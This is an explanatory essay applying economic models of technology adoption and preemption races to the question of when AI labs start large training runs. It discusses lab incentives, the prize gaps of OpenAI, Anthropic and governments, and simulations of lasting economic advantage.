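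These figures are upper limits, because a lab would choose the best length in this model only if it cared solely about computation per dollar by a deadline, and most labs also want to release their AI models soon. Sevilla and colleagues argue that the limit holds even if no lab does the calculation, because the lab that used the most computation for a new AI model in any quarter will be the one whose run was closest to the best length. Uncertainty about future progress should shorten runs further, since it discourages labs from tying up money in one long project.

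### Whether labs behave this way

Critics have compared the model with 95 past training runs and found little sign that developers give up newer hardware in exchange for more training time. The average run used chips that were two and a half years out of date, which roughly halved the performance per dollar. If developers were making this trade-off, longer runs should have used worse chips than shorter ones from the same year, but they did not. The longest run lasted six months, which is consistent with most of the proposed limits but also with many other explanations.

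Newer data support the point about old chips. Epoch AI measured how long each AI chip design was used to train the ten largest models of the day. For Nvidia's V100 and the designs that followed it, the median time from release to last known use was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. This median is slightly too high because Epoch AI counts to a model's publication instead of the end of its training. Even so, leading labs don't switch to the newest chip for every training run.

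If every lab used chips that were two and a half years old, a lab that started a year later would still get chips a year newer, so g would be unchanged. The model fits less well when a lab already owns its chips, because waiting then brings no new hardware. But hardware contributes only 0.30 of the total rate of 1.40, and removing it raises the limit from 8.6 months to 10.9. The criticism therefore weakens the model as a description of how labs decide but has little effect on the limit. A different rate of algorithmic progress would matter more. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, the limit would be 4.6 months with hardware included.

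Recent runs have been much shorter than any of these limits. Microsoft finished the first and main stage of training its MAI-Base-2 model in 38 days on 16,000 Nvidia chips, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2*. Marin, a project that develops language models in public, started the same stage for a model with 535 billion parameters at the beginning of September 2026 and planned to finish on December 1, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). At three months or less, both runs were too short for a later starter to overtake them through general progress alone. Labs probably stop this early because releasing late loses them customers and attention.

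Hardware also improves in steps. Nvidia (2026) reports that its Vera Rubin system trains models up to twice as fast as its predecessor, Blackwell Ultra. Waiting for a chip that is twice as fast at the same price brings an earlier finish only if the chip arrives before the run on current chips would be half done. A nine-month run is worth postponing for up to four and a half months, but a 38-day run for only 19 days. Most short runs begin and end between two generations of chips, so the lab would gain nothing by starting them slightly later.

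### When the early starter stays ahead

The calculation for the ten-year computation assumes that the lab is stuck with the machines it started with. If the lab can instead afford to move its unfinished work to the newest machines at any time, it finishes in 3.0 years, compared with 4.2 years for a lab that waits for the ideal moment to start. A newcomer can't overtake it, because both use equally fast machines and the early starter has already done part of the work. However, a lab with a fixed budget would get more computation per dollar by spending it all at the right moment.

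Renting makes it easy to change machines, but it also gives labs a reason to start late. With a fixed budget and falling prices, a lab does best to rent a very large number of chips for a short time just before its deadline. Sevilla and colleagues note that this works only if the lab needs a small fraction of the chips available for rent, which is unlikely for the largest runs. A lab that can rent this way faces nearly the same problem as in the solo date, where the project takes little time and the main question is when it will be cheap enough.

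Revenue can make an early start worthwhile even for a lab that others later overtake. If the hypothetical prize is an income of $10bn a year, a lab that invests $12.6bn at its solo date recovers the money, with interest, after 16 months of sales. The lab still won't have lost money if a better system then takes all its customers. A lab that had paid $62.5bn in year 4 would need almost ten years of sales to recover its investment. Early revenue can also pay for the new chips that keep a lab ahead.

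The early starter may also learn things that a lab can't learn by waiting. In 1982, one reader of Centauri Dreams ran a computation for a year on a machine that cost $100,000. A $400 home computer could later do the same job in under two hours, but if the reader had waited for it, they would have missed what they learned in 1982 by writing and testing the program. In the ten-year example, suppose a lab starts at once, finds a method that needs half the computation, and restarts on new machines after 2.8 years. It finishes almost nine months before a newcomer that starts at the 2.8-year mark with the old method.

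AI labs spend most of their computing budget on this kind of learning. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs behind released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D spending on computing in 2024. The shares were 12.3% at Z.ai (Zhipu AI) and 22.6% at MiniMax, over slightly different periods. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. We therefore can't infer much about the length of the whole project from a nine-month limit on the final run.

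If followers can copy the early starter's methods, the early starter keeps less of this advantage, and the followers should spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax's share fits that prediction but Z.ai's doesn't, and Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to settle the matter.

In late 2026 Anthropic delayed the main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that this is a very substantial delay when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Under the wait calculation, the effect on the finish date depends on how long the run would have taken. If g is 1.40 and the run would have taken three months, starting six weeks later delays the finish by about four weeks. If it would have taken 8.6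 months, the finish is only three days later, because the later run is nearly six weeks shorter.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a median delay of two to three days for the arrival of dangerous capabilities, and suspects the true figure is slightly higher. That estimate comes from a model of AI research as a whole, in which the lab's other research continues during the pause. A lab that also stopped its research would restart with no better methods, so it would lose more of the six weeks.

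## Adding a rival who may invest first

A lab without rivals would wait 6.3 years to invest in the hypothetical project, when it costs $12.6bn. If a second lab faces the same cost curve, $100bn prize and discount rate, and only the first to invest wins anything, each lab has a reason to invest before the other. The investment date keeps moving earlier as long as the winner would still make a profit.

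Either lab would break even by investing at 3.32 years, when the cost equals the prize. One lab invests then, paying $100bn for a prize of $100bn, while the other stays out, and neither makes a profit. A lab without rivals would have made $46.5bn in today's money. Economists call this profit, which the race eliminates, a rent.

The number of years lost follows from the two costs. A lab without rivals invests when the cost has fallen to rV / (r + g), while the winner of the race pays V, which is (r + g) / r times as much. Since the cost falls at the rate g, the time between the two dates is

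ln((r + g) / r) / g.

With r = 0.10 and g = 0.693, the ratio is 7.93, its logarithm is 2.07, and the race brings entry forward by 2.99 years. This gap doesn't depend on the prize or the starting cost. With a prize of $200bn, both dates would be a year earlier but still three years apart.

| Discount rate | Rate of cost decline | Solo date (years) | Entry in the race (years) | Years lost | Profit lost, valued today ($bn) |
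|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.693 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 46.5 |
| 2% | 0.693 | 8.5 | 3.3 | 5.2 | 82.0 |
| 20% | 0.693 | 5.5 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 25.9 |
| 10% | 0.347 | 11.0 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 25.9 |
| 10% | 1.40 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 65.2 |

At g = 1.40, Epoch AI's central figure, the race brings investment forward by only 1.9 years. It wastes more money, though, because the winner pays 15 times what a lab without rivals would have paid. Patient labs lose the most because they had the most to gain from waiting.

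Although the labs lose $46.5bn, customers get the technology three years sooner. If customers gained more than about $25bn a year beyond what they paid for it, their gain would outweigh the labs' loss, leaving aside any danger from the technology.

### Ties, stages and unequal costs

If both labs commit $100bn at 3.32 years and each has an even chance of winning, each expects to lose $50bn. Most models rule this out by assumption. *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games* (Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, 2014) assumes that when several firms try to invest at the same instant, only one succeeds and the others can reconsider before paying. Real labs have no such protection. A lab may not learn of its rival's commitment until weeks after it is made, so zero profit may be an optimistic forecast for two evenly matched, secretive labs.

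Investing in stages can have the opposite effect. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler cite a result by Mills that when firms have to invest in separate steps, threatening to preempt a rival costs money, so the firm that goes first can keep almost all of the profit it would have made alone. A lab that has to secure a site and a power supply before it can order chips is in a similar position, because a rival must spend something before it can credibly threaten to go first.

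The race also destroys less profit when one lab has lower costs. Suppose one lab pays 40% of what its rival pays. The rival can't profitably enter before 3.32 years, so the lower-cost lab needs to enter only just before then. It pays $40bn for the $100bn prize, and its profit is worth $43.0bn today. Without a rival, it would have waited until 5.0 years and made a profit worth $53.1bn today. The race therefore makes it enter 1.7 years earlier, but it keeps about four fifths of its profit.

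### When the second lab also earns something

In most markets the second firm to adopt a technology still earns something from it. The standard model has two firms and four possible rates of profit. Each firm earns π0 a year while neither has the technology. When one firm has it, that firm earns πL and the other earns πF. When both have it, each earns π2. Hoppe gives the usual assumptions as πL > π2 > π0 > πF and πL − π0 > π2 − πF. These mean that adopting the technology takes business from the other firm, and that the first firm to adopt gains more profit from adopting than the second does.

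Suppose that in the invented project a lab earns $10bn a year while it alone has the technology, and each lab earns $4bn a year once both have it. A lab without the technology earns nothing from this market. The original $100bn prize was made up of this $10bn a year, so the only change is that a second lab can now share the market.

The follower's decision is simpler because it has no one left to race. It should invest when the saving from waiting, (r + g)C a year, has fallen to the $4bn a year it would earn. That happens after 7.6 years, when the cost is $4bn / 0.793, or $5.0bn. The leader can work this out in advance, so it knows that if it enters before then, it will earn $10bn a year until year 7.6 and $4bn a year afterwards.

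The table gives the value of each role in today's money, depending on when the leader enters.

| Leader enters (years) | Value of leading ($bn) | Value of following ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | −2.8 | 16.3 |
| 5.0 | 13.7 | 16.3 |
| 5.4 | 16.3 | 16.3 |
| 6.0 | 18.3 | 16.3 |
| 6.3 | 18.5 | 16.3 |
| 7.0 | 17.8 | 16.3 |
| 7.6 | 16.3 | 16.3 |

The value of leading starts far below zero, rises as the project gets cheaper, and peaks at 6.3 years, the solo date. It then falls, because a later leader has less time alone in the market. The value of following stays at $16.3bn, because the follower always enters at 7.6 years and earns nothing before then. Leading becomes worth more than following at 5.4 years, and the two are equal again at 7.6.

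### Fixed plans and plans that can change

In Reinganum's model, both firms choose their dates at the start and keep to them. In the example, one lab commits to 6.3 years and the other to 7.6, and the leader ends up $2.2bn better off than the follower. The follower still wouldn't gain by going first. If it moved its date to 6.2 years, it would have the market to itself for only about six weeks, because the other lab would still enter at 6.3 years. Its project would be worth $14.6bn, less than the $16.3bn it gets by following.

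In Fudenberg and Tirole's version, each firm sees what the other does and can respond at once. A lab that enters at 6.2 years now has the market to itself until 7.6, because its rival, having lost the lead, waits for the lower price. Going first is therefore worth nearly $18.5bn, so both labs want to. Each tries to enter before the other, which moves the first entry back to 5.4 years, when leading is worth no more than following. The leader pays $24.3bn instead of $12.6bn, the follower still enters at 7.6 years, and both labs end up with $16.3bn.

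Economists call this result rent equalization. If leading were worth more than following at the date of the first entry, the follower could have done better by entering just before the leader. If leading were worth less, the leader would have done better to let its rival go first. Tan uses the same equality to determine when AGI is deployed.

Rent equalization still leaves each lab with the $16.3bn, because the follower can count on that amount whatever the leader does. In the winner-take-all race, the follower gets nothing, so the leader's profit falls to zero too. An analyst can therefore estimate what a race between two equal labs is worth to each of them from what the loser could still earn.

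The leader's costs are sunk, so its rival can't expect to drive it out by entering early. Steg explains that the second firm gains less once it has a competitor, too little to justify paying the current price. At 5.4 years, the second lab could pay $24.3bn for an income worth $40bn, for a profit worth $9.2bn today. Waiting until 7.6 years is worth $7.1bn more.

Which version fits AI labs better depends on how easily they can change their plans. Petrakis (1994) argues in *Technology Diffusion in a Differentiated Industry* that treating dates as fixed makes sense only when changing them would be prohibitively expensive. Long contracts for chips and electricity make a lab's dates harder to change, while a lab that can start a training run at short notice on chips it already has is closer to Fudenberg and Tirole's firms. In the softer-prize example, the choice of model moves the first entry by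 almost a year but changes the leader's value by only $2.2bn.

Economists also disagree about why firms enter at different times when their dates are fixed. In Reinganum (1981), *Market Structure and the Diffusion of New Technology*, identical firms adopt one after another, even when there are infinitely many of them, and Reinganum attributes this purely to strategic behavior. Quirmbach, in a later paper, attributes it to each new adopter gaining less than the one before, and Petrakis follows him. The example supports Quirmbach's explanation, because with fixed dates the leader's 6.3 years depends only on the $10bn a year it gains by adopting, and the follower's 7.6 years only on its $4bn. A single owner of two projects that added $10bn and $4bn a year would choose the same dates.

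Petrakis also compares the firms' adoption dates with those that would be best for firms and customers together. When dates are fixed in advance, the first firm always adopts too late, because it receives only part of the benefit. When firms can preempt each other, the first adoption may come too early, but only if their products are close substitutes. In that case, much of the profit from the new technology comes from taking the rival's customers, which does little for society.

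### Doubts about the rival

In the race for the $100bn prize, each lab is certain that its rival could and would go first. *Reputations in the adoption of a new technology* (Hendricks, 1992) shows that even a small doubt about this preserves some profit. In the model, a firm is either an innovator or an imitator, and an imitator can copy a technology but can't introduce it. Each firm knows only its own type. A firm that believes its rival is an imitator has no reason to hurry, so an innovator can hold back and let its rival suspect that it is an imitator.

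Neither firm enters for a while after the break-even date. Each innovator then enters at a random time, and the longer a firm waits, the more its rival suspects that it is an imitator. By the solo date every innovator has entered. In the winner-take-all example, Hendricks's equations imply that if each lab thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival can't go first, both wait until leading is worth 10% of its maximum. Innovators then start to enter after 3.4 years, about five weeks later than if each lab were sure its rival could go first, and their expected profit is $4.7bn instead of zero. If the chance is 50%, they start after 3.9 years and expect a profit of $23bn.

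Hendricks finds that firms can cooperate for a long time even when the doubt is small, if the value of following rises almost as fast as the value of leading. A firm then loses little by being overtaken. In the invented race, the follower's value is always zero and a 10% doubt saves only 10% of the profit, so a lab would need serious doubts about its rival before it could safely wait much longer.

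### When both labs can wait

Fudenberg and Tirole also describe an equilibrium in which both firms adopt together, later than either would alone. This late joint adoption is possible when the gain from preemption is small. The firms would choose the joint date that is best for both, when the cost has fallen to

C = (π2 − π0) / (r + g).

The plan holds if adopting together on that date is worth at least as much to each firm as the most it could get by going first.

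The softer-prize example fails this test because adopting together is worth at most $16.3bn to each lab, at 7.6 years, while going first at 6.3 years is worth $18.5bn. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler point out that late joint adoption is impossible whenever a firm's profit before it invests doesn't depend on whether its rival has invested. A lab in that position has no business to lose, so it gains nothing from persuading its rival to wait.

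Suppose instead that both labs already sell an older system and each earns $3bn a year from it. If only one lab has the new system, it earns $5.5bn a year and its rival's income falls to $2bn. When both have it, each earns $4bn. The best date for both to invest together is now 9.6 years, and waiting for it is worth $33.3bn to each lab, including the income from the old system. If one lab invested before then, its best date would be 8.3 years. Its rival would follow only four months later, and the early lab would end up with $33.2bn, so neither lab gains by going first.

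The race is also an equilibrium. If each lab expects the other to preempt it, the first enters at 7.2 years and the second at 8.6, and each ends up with $32.5bn. According to Hendricks, Fudenberg and Tirole give several arguments for expecting the later joint date instead. The joint date is better for both labs, but it depends on each lab's confidence that the other will wait. It would also stop being an equilibrium if a lab alone with the new system earned more than about $6.2bn a year, because going first would then be more profitable than waiting.

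Late joint adoption therefore fits a modest improvement to a product that both firms already sell, if a rival can match the improvement quickly. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for open-weight models, the same length as the lead in this example. A short lead isn't enough by itself to make both labs wait, because a lab that could earn a great deal in four months would still want to go first.

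### More than two labs

Adding more labs to the winner-take-all race changes nothing, since two are enough to remove all the profit. With a softer prize, a third lab matters a great deal even if it never enters. Suppose there are three labs but only two can earn anything, on the same terms as before. The lab left out gets nothing, so the last lab to enter can't expect a profit either. It enters at 4.6 years, when the cost has fallen to $40bn, the value of earning $4bn a year forever. The other entrant would gain nothing by entering earlier to be alone for a while, because the project would be too expensive. Both therefore enter at 4.6 years and make no profit, whereas they would have made $16.3bn each without the third lab.

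If the third lab can also earn something, the first entry may come later than with two labs. Suppose each lab earns $2bn a year once all three have the technology. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler solve such games backwards from the last entrant, which has nobody left to race. In this example, the last lab enters at 8.6 years, for a profit worth $7.4bn today. The second entry must be early enough that its value is also $7.4bn, which happens at 6.9 years. The same condition puts the first entry at 5.8 years.

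Adding a competitor can delay the first system. With two labs, the first enters at 5.4 years, and adding a third delays that entry by about five months. The third lab makes the race to be second harder, so the second lab enters at 6.9 years instead of 7.6. The leader therefore has less time alone and less reason to hurry.

If competition to be second is intense enough, the first two labs enter at the same time. For example, if two labs sharing the market each earn $6bn a year instead of $4bn, with the other figures unchanged, two labs enter together at 6.0 years and the third follows at 8.6. The extra profit from being alone is too small to cover the cost of entering earlier. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler use this result to argue that preemption alone can produce clusters of adoption, even though economists often infer that firms learned from each other when one firm's adoption seems to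 speed up others. Two labs that launch similar systems in the same month may also have learned nothing from each other.

In this model all the labs end up with the same profit, however many there are. Fudenberg and Tirole had shown that this need not be true with more than two firms. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler get a different result because they assume that a firm's earnings before it invests don't depend on how many others have already invested. If labs lose income from existing products each time a rival enters, their profits may not be equal.

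### When it pays to go second

A lab may also prefer its rival to go first. *Better Late than Early* (Dutta, Lach and Rustichini, 1993) models a technology that gets better with time instead of cheaper. Two firms can each release one product. The first to enter sells a basic version and has the market to itself for a while, while the second keeps developing to sell a better version later.

The outcome depends on whether leading becomes more valuable than following before or after the date that maximizes the leader's profit. If before, the firms race to enter and earn equal profits, as in Fudenberg and Tirole's model. If after, one firm enters on that date and the other enters later and earns more. Dutta and colleagues call this a maturation equilibrium. Neither firm loses profit by entering early to get ahead. The first firm would rather go second, but it can't make its rival go first, and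 waiting longer would only reduce its own profit.

In their numerical example, maturation requires customers who differ enough in how much they value quality that the basic and better versions can sell side by side. Later work casts doubt on how often maturation occurs. Hoppe describes a study with Lehmann-Grube of a similar model, where firms always race if quality improves at no cost to them. Going second is worthwhile only when each further year of development is expensive enough. This condition may hold for AI labs, since they spend heavily on research while they wait, but a follower that benefits mostly from progress made elsewhere is closer to the case where firms race.

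Dutta and colleagues also ask which firm goes first when one firm already has a product that the new one would replace. The established firm has more reason to wait, but its rival knows this and can let its own best date pass to show that it intends to be second. The established firm then does best to go first, unless its existing profits are so large that it would still rather wait.

Cheap copying is the other main reason to go second. *R&D Rivalry with Licensing or Imitation* (Katz and Shapiro, 1987) shows that a firm can benefit from a rival's innovation by copying or licensing it. It also finds that dominant firms tend to develop minor innovations, but develop major ones only if imitation is difficult. *Innovation and imitation incentives in dynamic duopoly* (Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel, 2014) compares vaccines with ordinary drugs, which competitors can copy cheaply without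 patents. Vaccines are harder to copy because much of the difficulty of making one lies in production steps that a competitor can't work out from the finished product, and because a copy needs its own clinical trials.

In their model, firms race when copying is expensive and wait when it is cheap, each hoping the other will go first. They are best off when the cost of copying is in between. The softer-prize example behaves the same way. The table assumes that once the leader has entered, the follower can build the system for a given share of its current price.

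| Follower's cost, as a share of the current price | Leader enters (years) | Follower enters (years) | Value of leading ($bn) | Value of following ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150% | 5.0 | 8.2 | 15.4 | 15.4 |
| 100% | 5.4 | 7.6 | 16.3 | 16.3 |
| 71% | 6.3 | 7.1 | 17.1 | 17.1 |
| 33% | 7.6 or later | Immediately afterwards | 16.3 at most | 17.9 at most |

A 29% saving on the follower's cost is enough to end the race. The leader can then invest on its solo date because its rival does just as well by following. If training on the leader's outputs cut the follower's cost to a third, no date would make leading better than following. A lab that had to go first would invest at 7.6 years, and its rival would copy it at once. Since each lab would rather follow, both may wait beyond that date, even though the project is already profitable.

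Labs can influence which of these cases they are in. Billette de Villemeur and colleagues point out that an innovator can raise the value of going first by making its product harder to copy or by selling licenses. An AI lab that stops rivals from training on its outputs protects its lead in the same way, but it also gives every lab a stronger reason to race for the next lead.

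## Working out what each lab stands to gain or lose

In the winner-take-all race, labs care only about profit, so a losing lab gets nothing no matter who wins. Real labs often do care who wins. Some people in AI think a rival's system could do great harm, while others have promised to help a careful rival that gets ahead. These attitudes affect how much a lab will pay to be first, so they can change when the race happens.

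Suppose a lab gets W if it wins and L if its rival wins, both valued on the day the winner invests and before subtracting the lab's own costs. If the lab invests in year t, the result in today's money is

e^(−rt) × (W − C(t)).

If its rival invests on that day instead, the lab gets e^(−rt) × L. The lab would rather go first once W − C(t) is greater than L, which happens when the cost has fallen below

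W − L.

A lab's prize gap is the difference between how much it values its own success and how much it values its rival's. The prize gap and the cost curve together determine the break-even date. A lab that values its own success at $200bn and its rival's at $150bn has a prize gap of $50bn and breaks even after 4.3 years. A commercial lab that gets either $100bn or nothing values winning only half as much, but its prize gap is $100bn, so it breaks even a year earlier.

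### Patience and the date of the race

The discount rate cancels out when a lab compares winning with losing, because both would happen on the same day. The race in the invented example therefore stays at 3.3 years at every discount rate. A lab without a rival compares investing today with investing later, so its solo date depends on the discount rate.

Patient labs can race to enter earlier than impatient ones if the prize is a stream of income, because they value the stream more highly. An income of $10bn a year forever is worth $500bn to a lab with a 2% discount rate. Two such labs would race to enter after one year, when the project's cost has fallen to $500bn. Either would wait 6.2 years if it had no rival.

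Tan cites Growiec and Prettner, who find that people become more impatient as the risk of extinction rises. With a fixed prize, this impatience would bring forward the solo date but not the date of a winner-take-all race.

### Three rivals for a commercial lab

When costs are equal, the lab with the larger prize gap enters first, on its solo date or just before its rival's break-even date, whichever comes sooner. The table shows a commercial lab, which would wait 6.3 years if alone, against three different rivals.

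| Rival | Rival gets if it wins ($bn) | Rival gets if the commercial lab wins ($bn) | Rival's prize gap ($bn) | Rival breaks even (years) | First entry (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another commercial lab | 100 | 0 | 100 | 3.3 | 3.3, by either |
| A lab that fears the commercial lab | 100 | −50 | 150 | 2.7 | 3.3, by the fearful lab |
| A lab that trusts the commercial lab | 100 | 80 | 20 | 5.6 | 5.6, by the commercial lab |

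The fearful lab would pay up to $150bn, but it can win by paying $100bn. The commercial lab can't enter profitably until 3.3 years from now, so the fearful lab waits until just before then to invest. It makes no profit, but it avoids a loss with a present value of $35.9bn. Its fear changes who wins, but the investment happens at the same time as it would in a race between two commercial labs.

The trusting lab would pay only $20bn to win, because it gets $80bn if it loses. The commercial lab can therefore wait 5.6 years. Its profit is then worth $45.5bn today, only $1bn less than if it had no rival. If the trusting lab valued the commercial lab's success at more than $87.4bn, the commercial lab could wait the full 6.3 years.

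The commercial lab's patience matters again here because it has some freedom to choose when to enter. With a 2% discount rate, it would prefer to wait 8.5 years, so having to enter at 5.6 years costs it more than $10bn. With a 20% rate, it would enter at 5.5 years anyway, so the trusting lab would have no effect on it.

### Labs founded out of fear

A lab can make the technology arrive sooner even if its founders would prefer that nobody build it. Suppose the founders expect $20bn of harm if they build the system themselves and $120bn if the commercial lab does. If they had no rival, they would never build. But their prize gap is −20 − (−120), or $100bn, the same as the commercial lab's. Once their lab exists, one of the two enters at 3.3 years, whereas the commercial lab alone would have entered at 6.3.

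The founders are then worse off by their own standards. If they win, they pay $100bn and cause $20bn of harm. If they lose, the harm is $120bn on the same date. Either way, the total is worth $86.1bn today. If they had never started the lab, the commercial lab would have waited 6.3 years, and the harm would have been worth $63.9bn today.

Founders who fear the commercial lab more may still be right to start their own. If they expected $170bn of harm from it, staying out would cost them $90.5bn in today's money, slightly more than the $86.1bn cost of winning the race. Founding the lab also does less damage if two commercial labs are already racing, because a lab will then enter at 3.3 years anyway and a third competitor can only change which lab it is.

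The worst case is when each lab fears the other winning. If each would gain $100bn by winning and lose $50bn if the other won, the race ends at 2.7 years, when the winner pays $150bn for a prize worth $100bn. Both labs are then $50bn worse off, valued at that date, than if neither had built anything.

Fear creates a prize gap only if a lab thinks its rival is more dangerous than itself. In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things", and that the answer is for no one to have the ring (Euronews, 2026). A lab that cared only about this danger and thought AGI would be as dangerous in its own hands as in anyone else's would have a prize gap of zero.

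### OpenAI's promise to assist

OpenAI's founding documents describe something close to the trusting lab. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. OpenAI also said it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe AGI. These statements imply a prize gap close to zero for a rival that qualified.

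The promise slows a rival's plans only if the rival believes it and expects to qualify. OpenAI would decide which projects were value-aligned, and it argued in the same charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to have any influence. OpenAI's prize gap could be large against a rival it distrusted, so an analyst should estimate a separate prize gap for each pair of labs.

A purely commercial lab would also profit from making such a promise falsely. If it persuaded its rival to wait until 5.6 years and then entered at 5.5, its profit would be worth $44.9bn today, compared with nothing in an open race. A statement of goodwill is therefore weak evidence unless the lab would lose something by breaking it.

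OpenAI's more recent statements make the promise harder to rely on. In April, Altman (2026) set out five principles in *Our principles* without repeating the promise. He wrote instead that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with other AGI efforts to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews reported this as the end of the promise. In June, OpenAI (2026) published a public policy agenda that named the five principles as its guide, but the charter on its website still contained the promise that month.

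OpenAI has also changed how much its investors can gain. *Planning for AGI and beyond* described a cap on shareholders' returns as a way to avoid an incentive to capture value without limit and deploy something catastrophic. In the invented race, capping one lab's gain at $50bn would move its break-even date to 4.3 years and let an uncapped commercial rival wait until then. OpenAI later announced that it would drop the cap, saying it had made sense when one AGI effort might dominate but not when there are many strong AGI companies. That suggests OpenAI expects a smaller prize gap than before, although removing the cap also makes it easier to raise money.

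*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in November 2026 that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control. They rank a badly controlled system below no system, but a rival can't tell from this what OpenAI would do if somebody else were about to build one, and the prize gap depends on that case. Altman and Brockman also wrote that OpenAI's pause in September came "at a real competitive cost", and argued for shared rules so that cautious labs don't fall behind.

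### Anthropic's reasons for being at the frontier

Anthropic is the obvious candidate for the fearful lab, but its chief executive says its strategy does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He describes the aim as a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that responsible practices are possible and competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to adopt them. Amodei says many recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, and that other companies become interested in the practice once those recruits tell them it was the reason.

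If this works, a rival's success does less harm and the prize gap shrinks. In the invented example, better practices that cut the fearful lab's loss from $50bn to $10bn would reduce its prize gap from $150bn to $110bn. The first entry would stay at 3.3 years because the commercial lab would still enter then. The date moves only when the gap falls below $100bn, which requires the formerly fearful lab to see some benefit in its rival's success.

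Amodei acknowledges that the strategy works better for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Like the founders in the example, Anthropic therefore has to judge whether safer practices are worth the time lost. Amodei thinks the company's record supports the strategy, and says it has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Nobody can observe the industry without Anthropic, so it is hard to check how much later the technology would have arrived.

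Amodei is less trusting of governments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and one of his reasons for building it at all is that holding back could leave it in their hands. Anthropic may therefore have a moderate prize gap against another American lab and a very large one against a lab under an authoritarian government.

Critics see profit as a simpler motive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a market of $30 trillion. Fear and profit are hard to tell apart during a race, because a $150bn gap between winning and losing gives the same break-even date whether all of it is profit or $50bn of it reflects fear of the rival winning. If the rival dropped out, the lab with $150bn of profit at stake would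 enter at 5.7 years, while the lab with $100bn would wait until 6.3.

### Large technology firms and states

On an earnings call in July 2024, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, said that the risk of under-investing in AI was dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing. This could mean that Alphabet has a large prize gap. But the remark is also partly about how much of the cost is sunk, because Pichai explained that the company could use spare infrastructure for other purposes, which makes over-investing cheaper.

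An established firm's existing business affects its solo date and its behavior in a race differently. Suppose a firm has a business worth $30bn that the new technology will destroy, whoever builds it. If the firm has no rival, it gains only $70bn by building and waits 6.8 years. In a race, it gains $70bn if it wins and loses $30bn if its rival wins, so its prize gap is $100bn and it breaks even at 3.3 years, the same as a newcomer. A firm that seemed slow to invest while it was alone can therefore be as willing as a newcomer to invest early once a rival appears.

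States talk about the race mostly in terms of what they would lose. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes the US government's AI Action Plan, which calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win. It also cites a congressional commission that recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and a review by Ó hÉigeartaigh that found no support in Chinese public rhetoric or investment for the view that China was racing to AGI. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes countries as having a growing stake in the most capable systems.

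A state can also hamper its rival instead of speeding up its own labs. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China and finds that they sabotage each other, even though both would grow fastest by cooperating. In the invented race, sabotage that doubled a rival's costs would delay the rival's break-even date by a year and let the other side wait a year longer. But Root also finds that the possibility of preemptive strikes makes the situation less stable.

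### How much is it worth to arrive first?

Estimates of the prize gap range from almost nothing to the survival of a country. Tan makes the extreme assumption that the second country to reach AGI gets roughly nothing and loses its sovereignty. In the invented example, a lab with a gap of $1,000bn would pay the full price today.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a report for the research organization RAND, examines when an early lead would last. It defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance. Better AI leads to wider use, which teaches the leader how to improve its AI and brings in income to buy more hardware. But knowledge also spreads, which helps the follower catch up. Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of two competing economies, varying the assumed strength of these forces and giving one economy a head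 start of three to 24 months.

The gap closed in about a fifth of the runs. In 39–62% of all runs, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded, the leader had 100 times the follower's income within 20 years. Even a three-month head start was often enough to produce a gap this large. In most of the remaining runs, the leader kept a modest lead, with income about 30% higher than the follower's on average after 20 years.

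These percentages depend on the ranges from which Sytsma drew the assumptions, so they are not probabilities. The most important assumption is whether a lead in AI technology reinforces itself, as it might if AI systems improve themselves. Sytsma varied this effect from −0.30 to 0.50 a year, with every value equally likely, so it was positive in about five eighths of the runs. Those runs produced 96% of the 100-fold gaps, which implies that a 100-fold gap appeared in nearly four fifths of them and in only about one in 18 of the others. A reader who doubts that AI will improve itself much faster than rivals can copy it should therefore expect a much smaller prize gap.

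A rival may also be able to respond in time. Sytsma modeled a strong effort to restrict the leader's technology and hardware, starting when the leader's income had reached five times the follower's. The effort prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of cases without self-reinforcing technology, but in only 12% of cases with it. The model leaves out accidents and loss of control, and it assumes that AGI can completely replace human labor.

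Even a lasting advantage takes time to build, so it is worth more to a patient actor. The runs with self-reinforcing technology took about ten years on average to reach the 100-fold gap. When the technology arrives, a $100bn gain ten years away is worth $81.9bn to a state with a 2% discount rate and $36.8bn to a firm with a 10% rate. In the invented example, the state would break even after 3.6 years and the firm after 4.8. Governments that take a long view may therefore have more reason to race than the companies they regulate.

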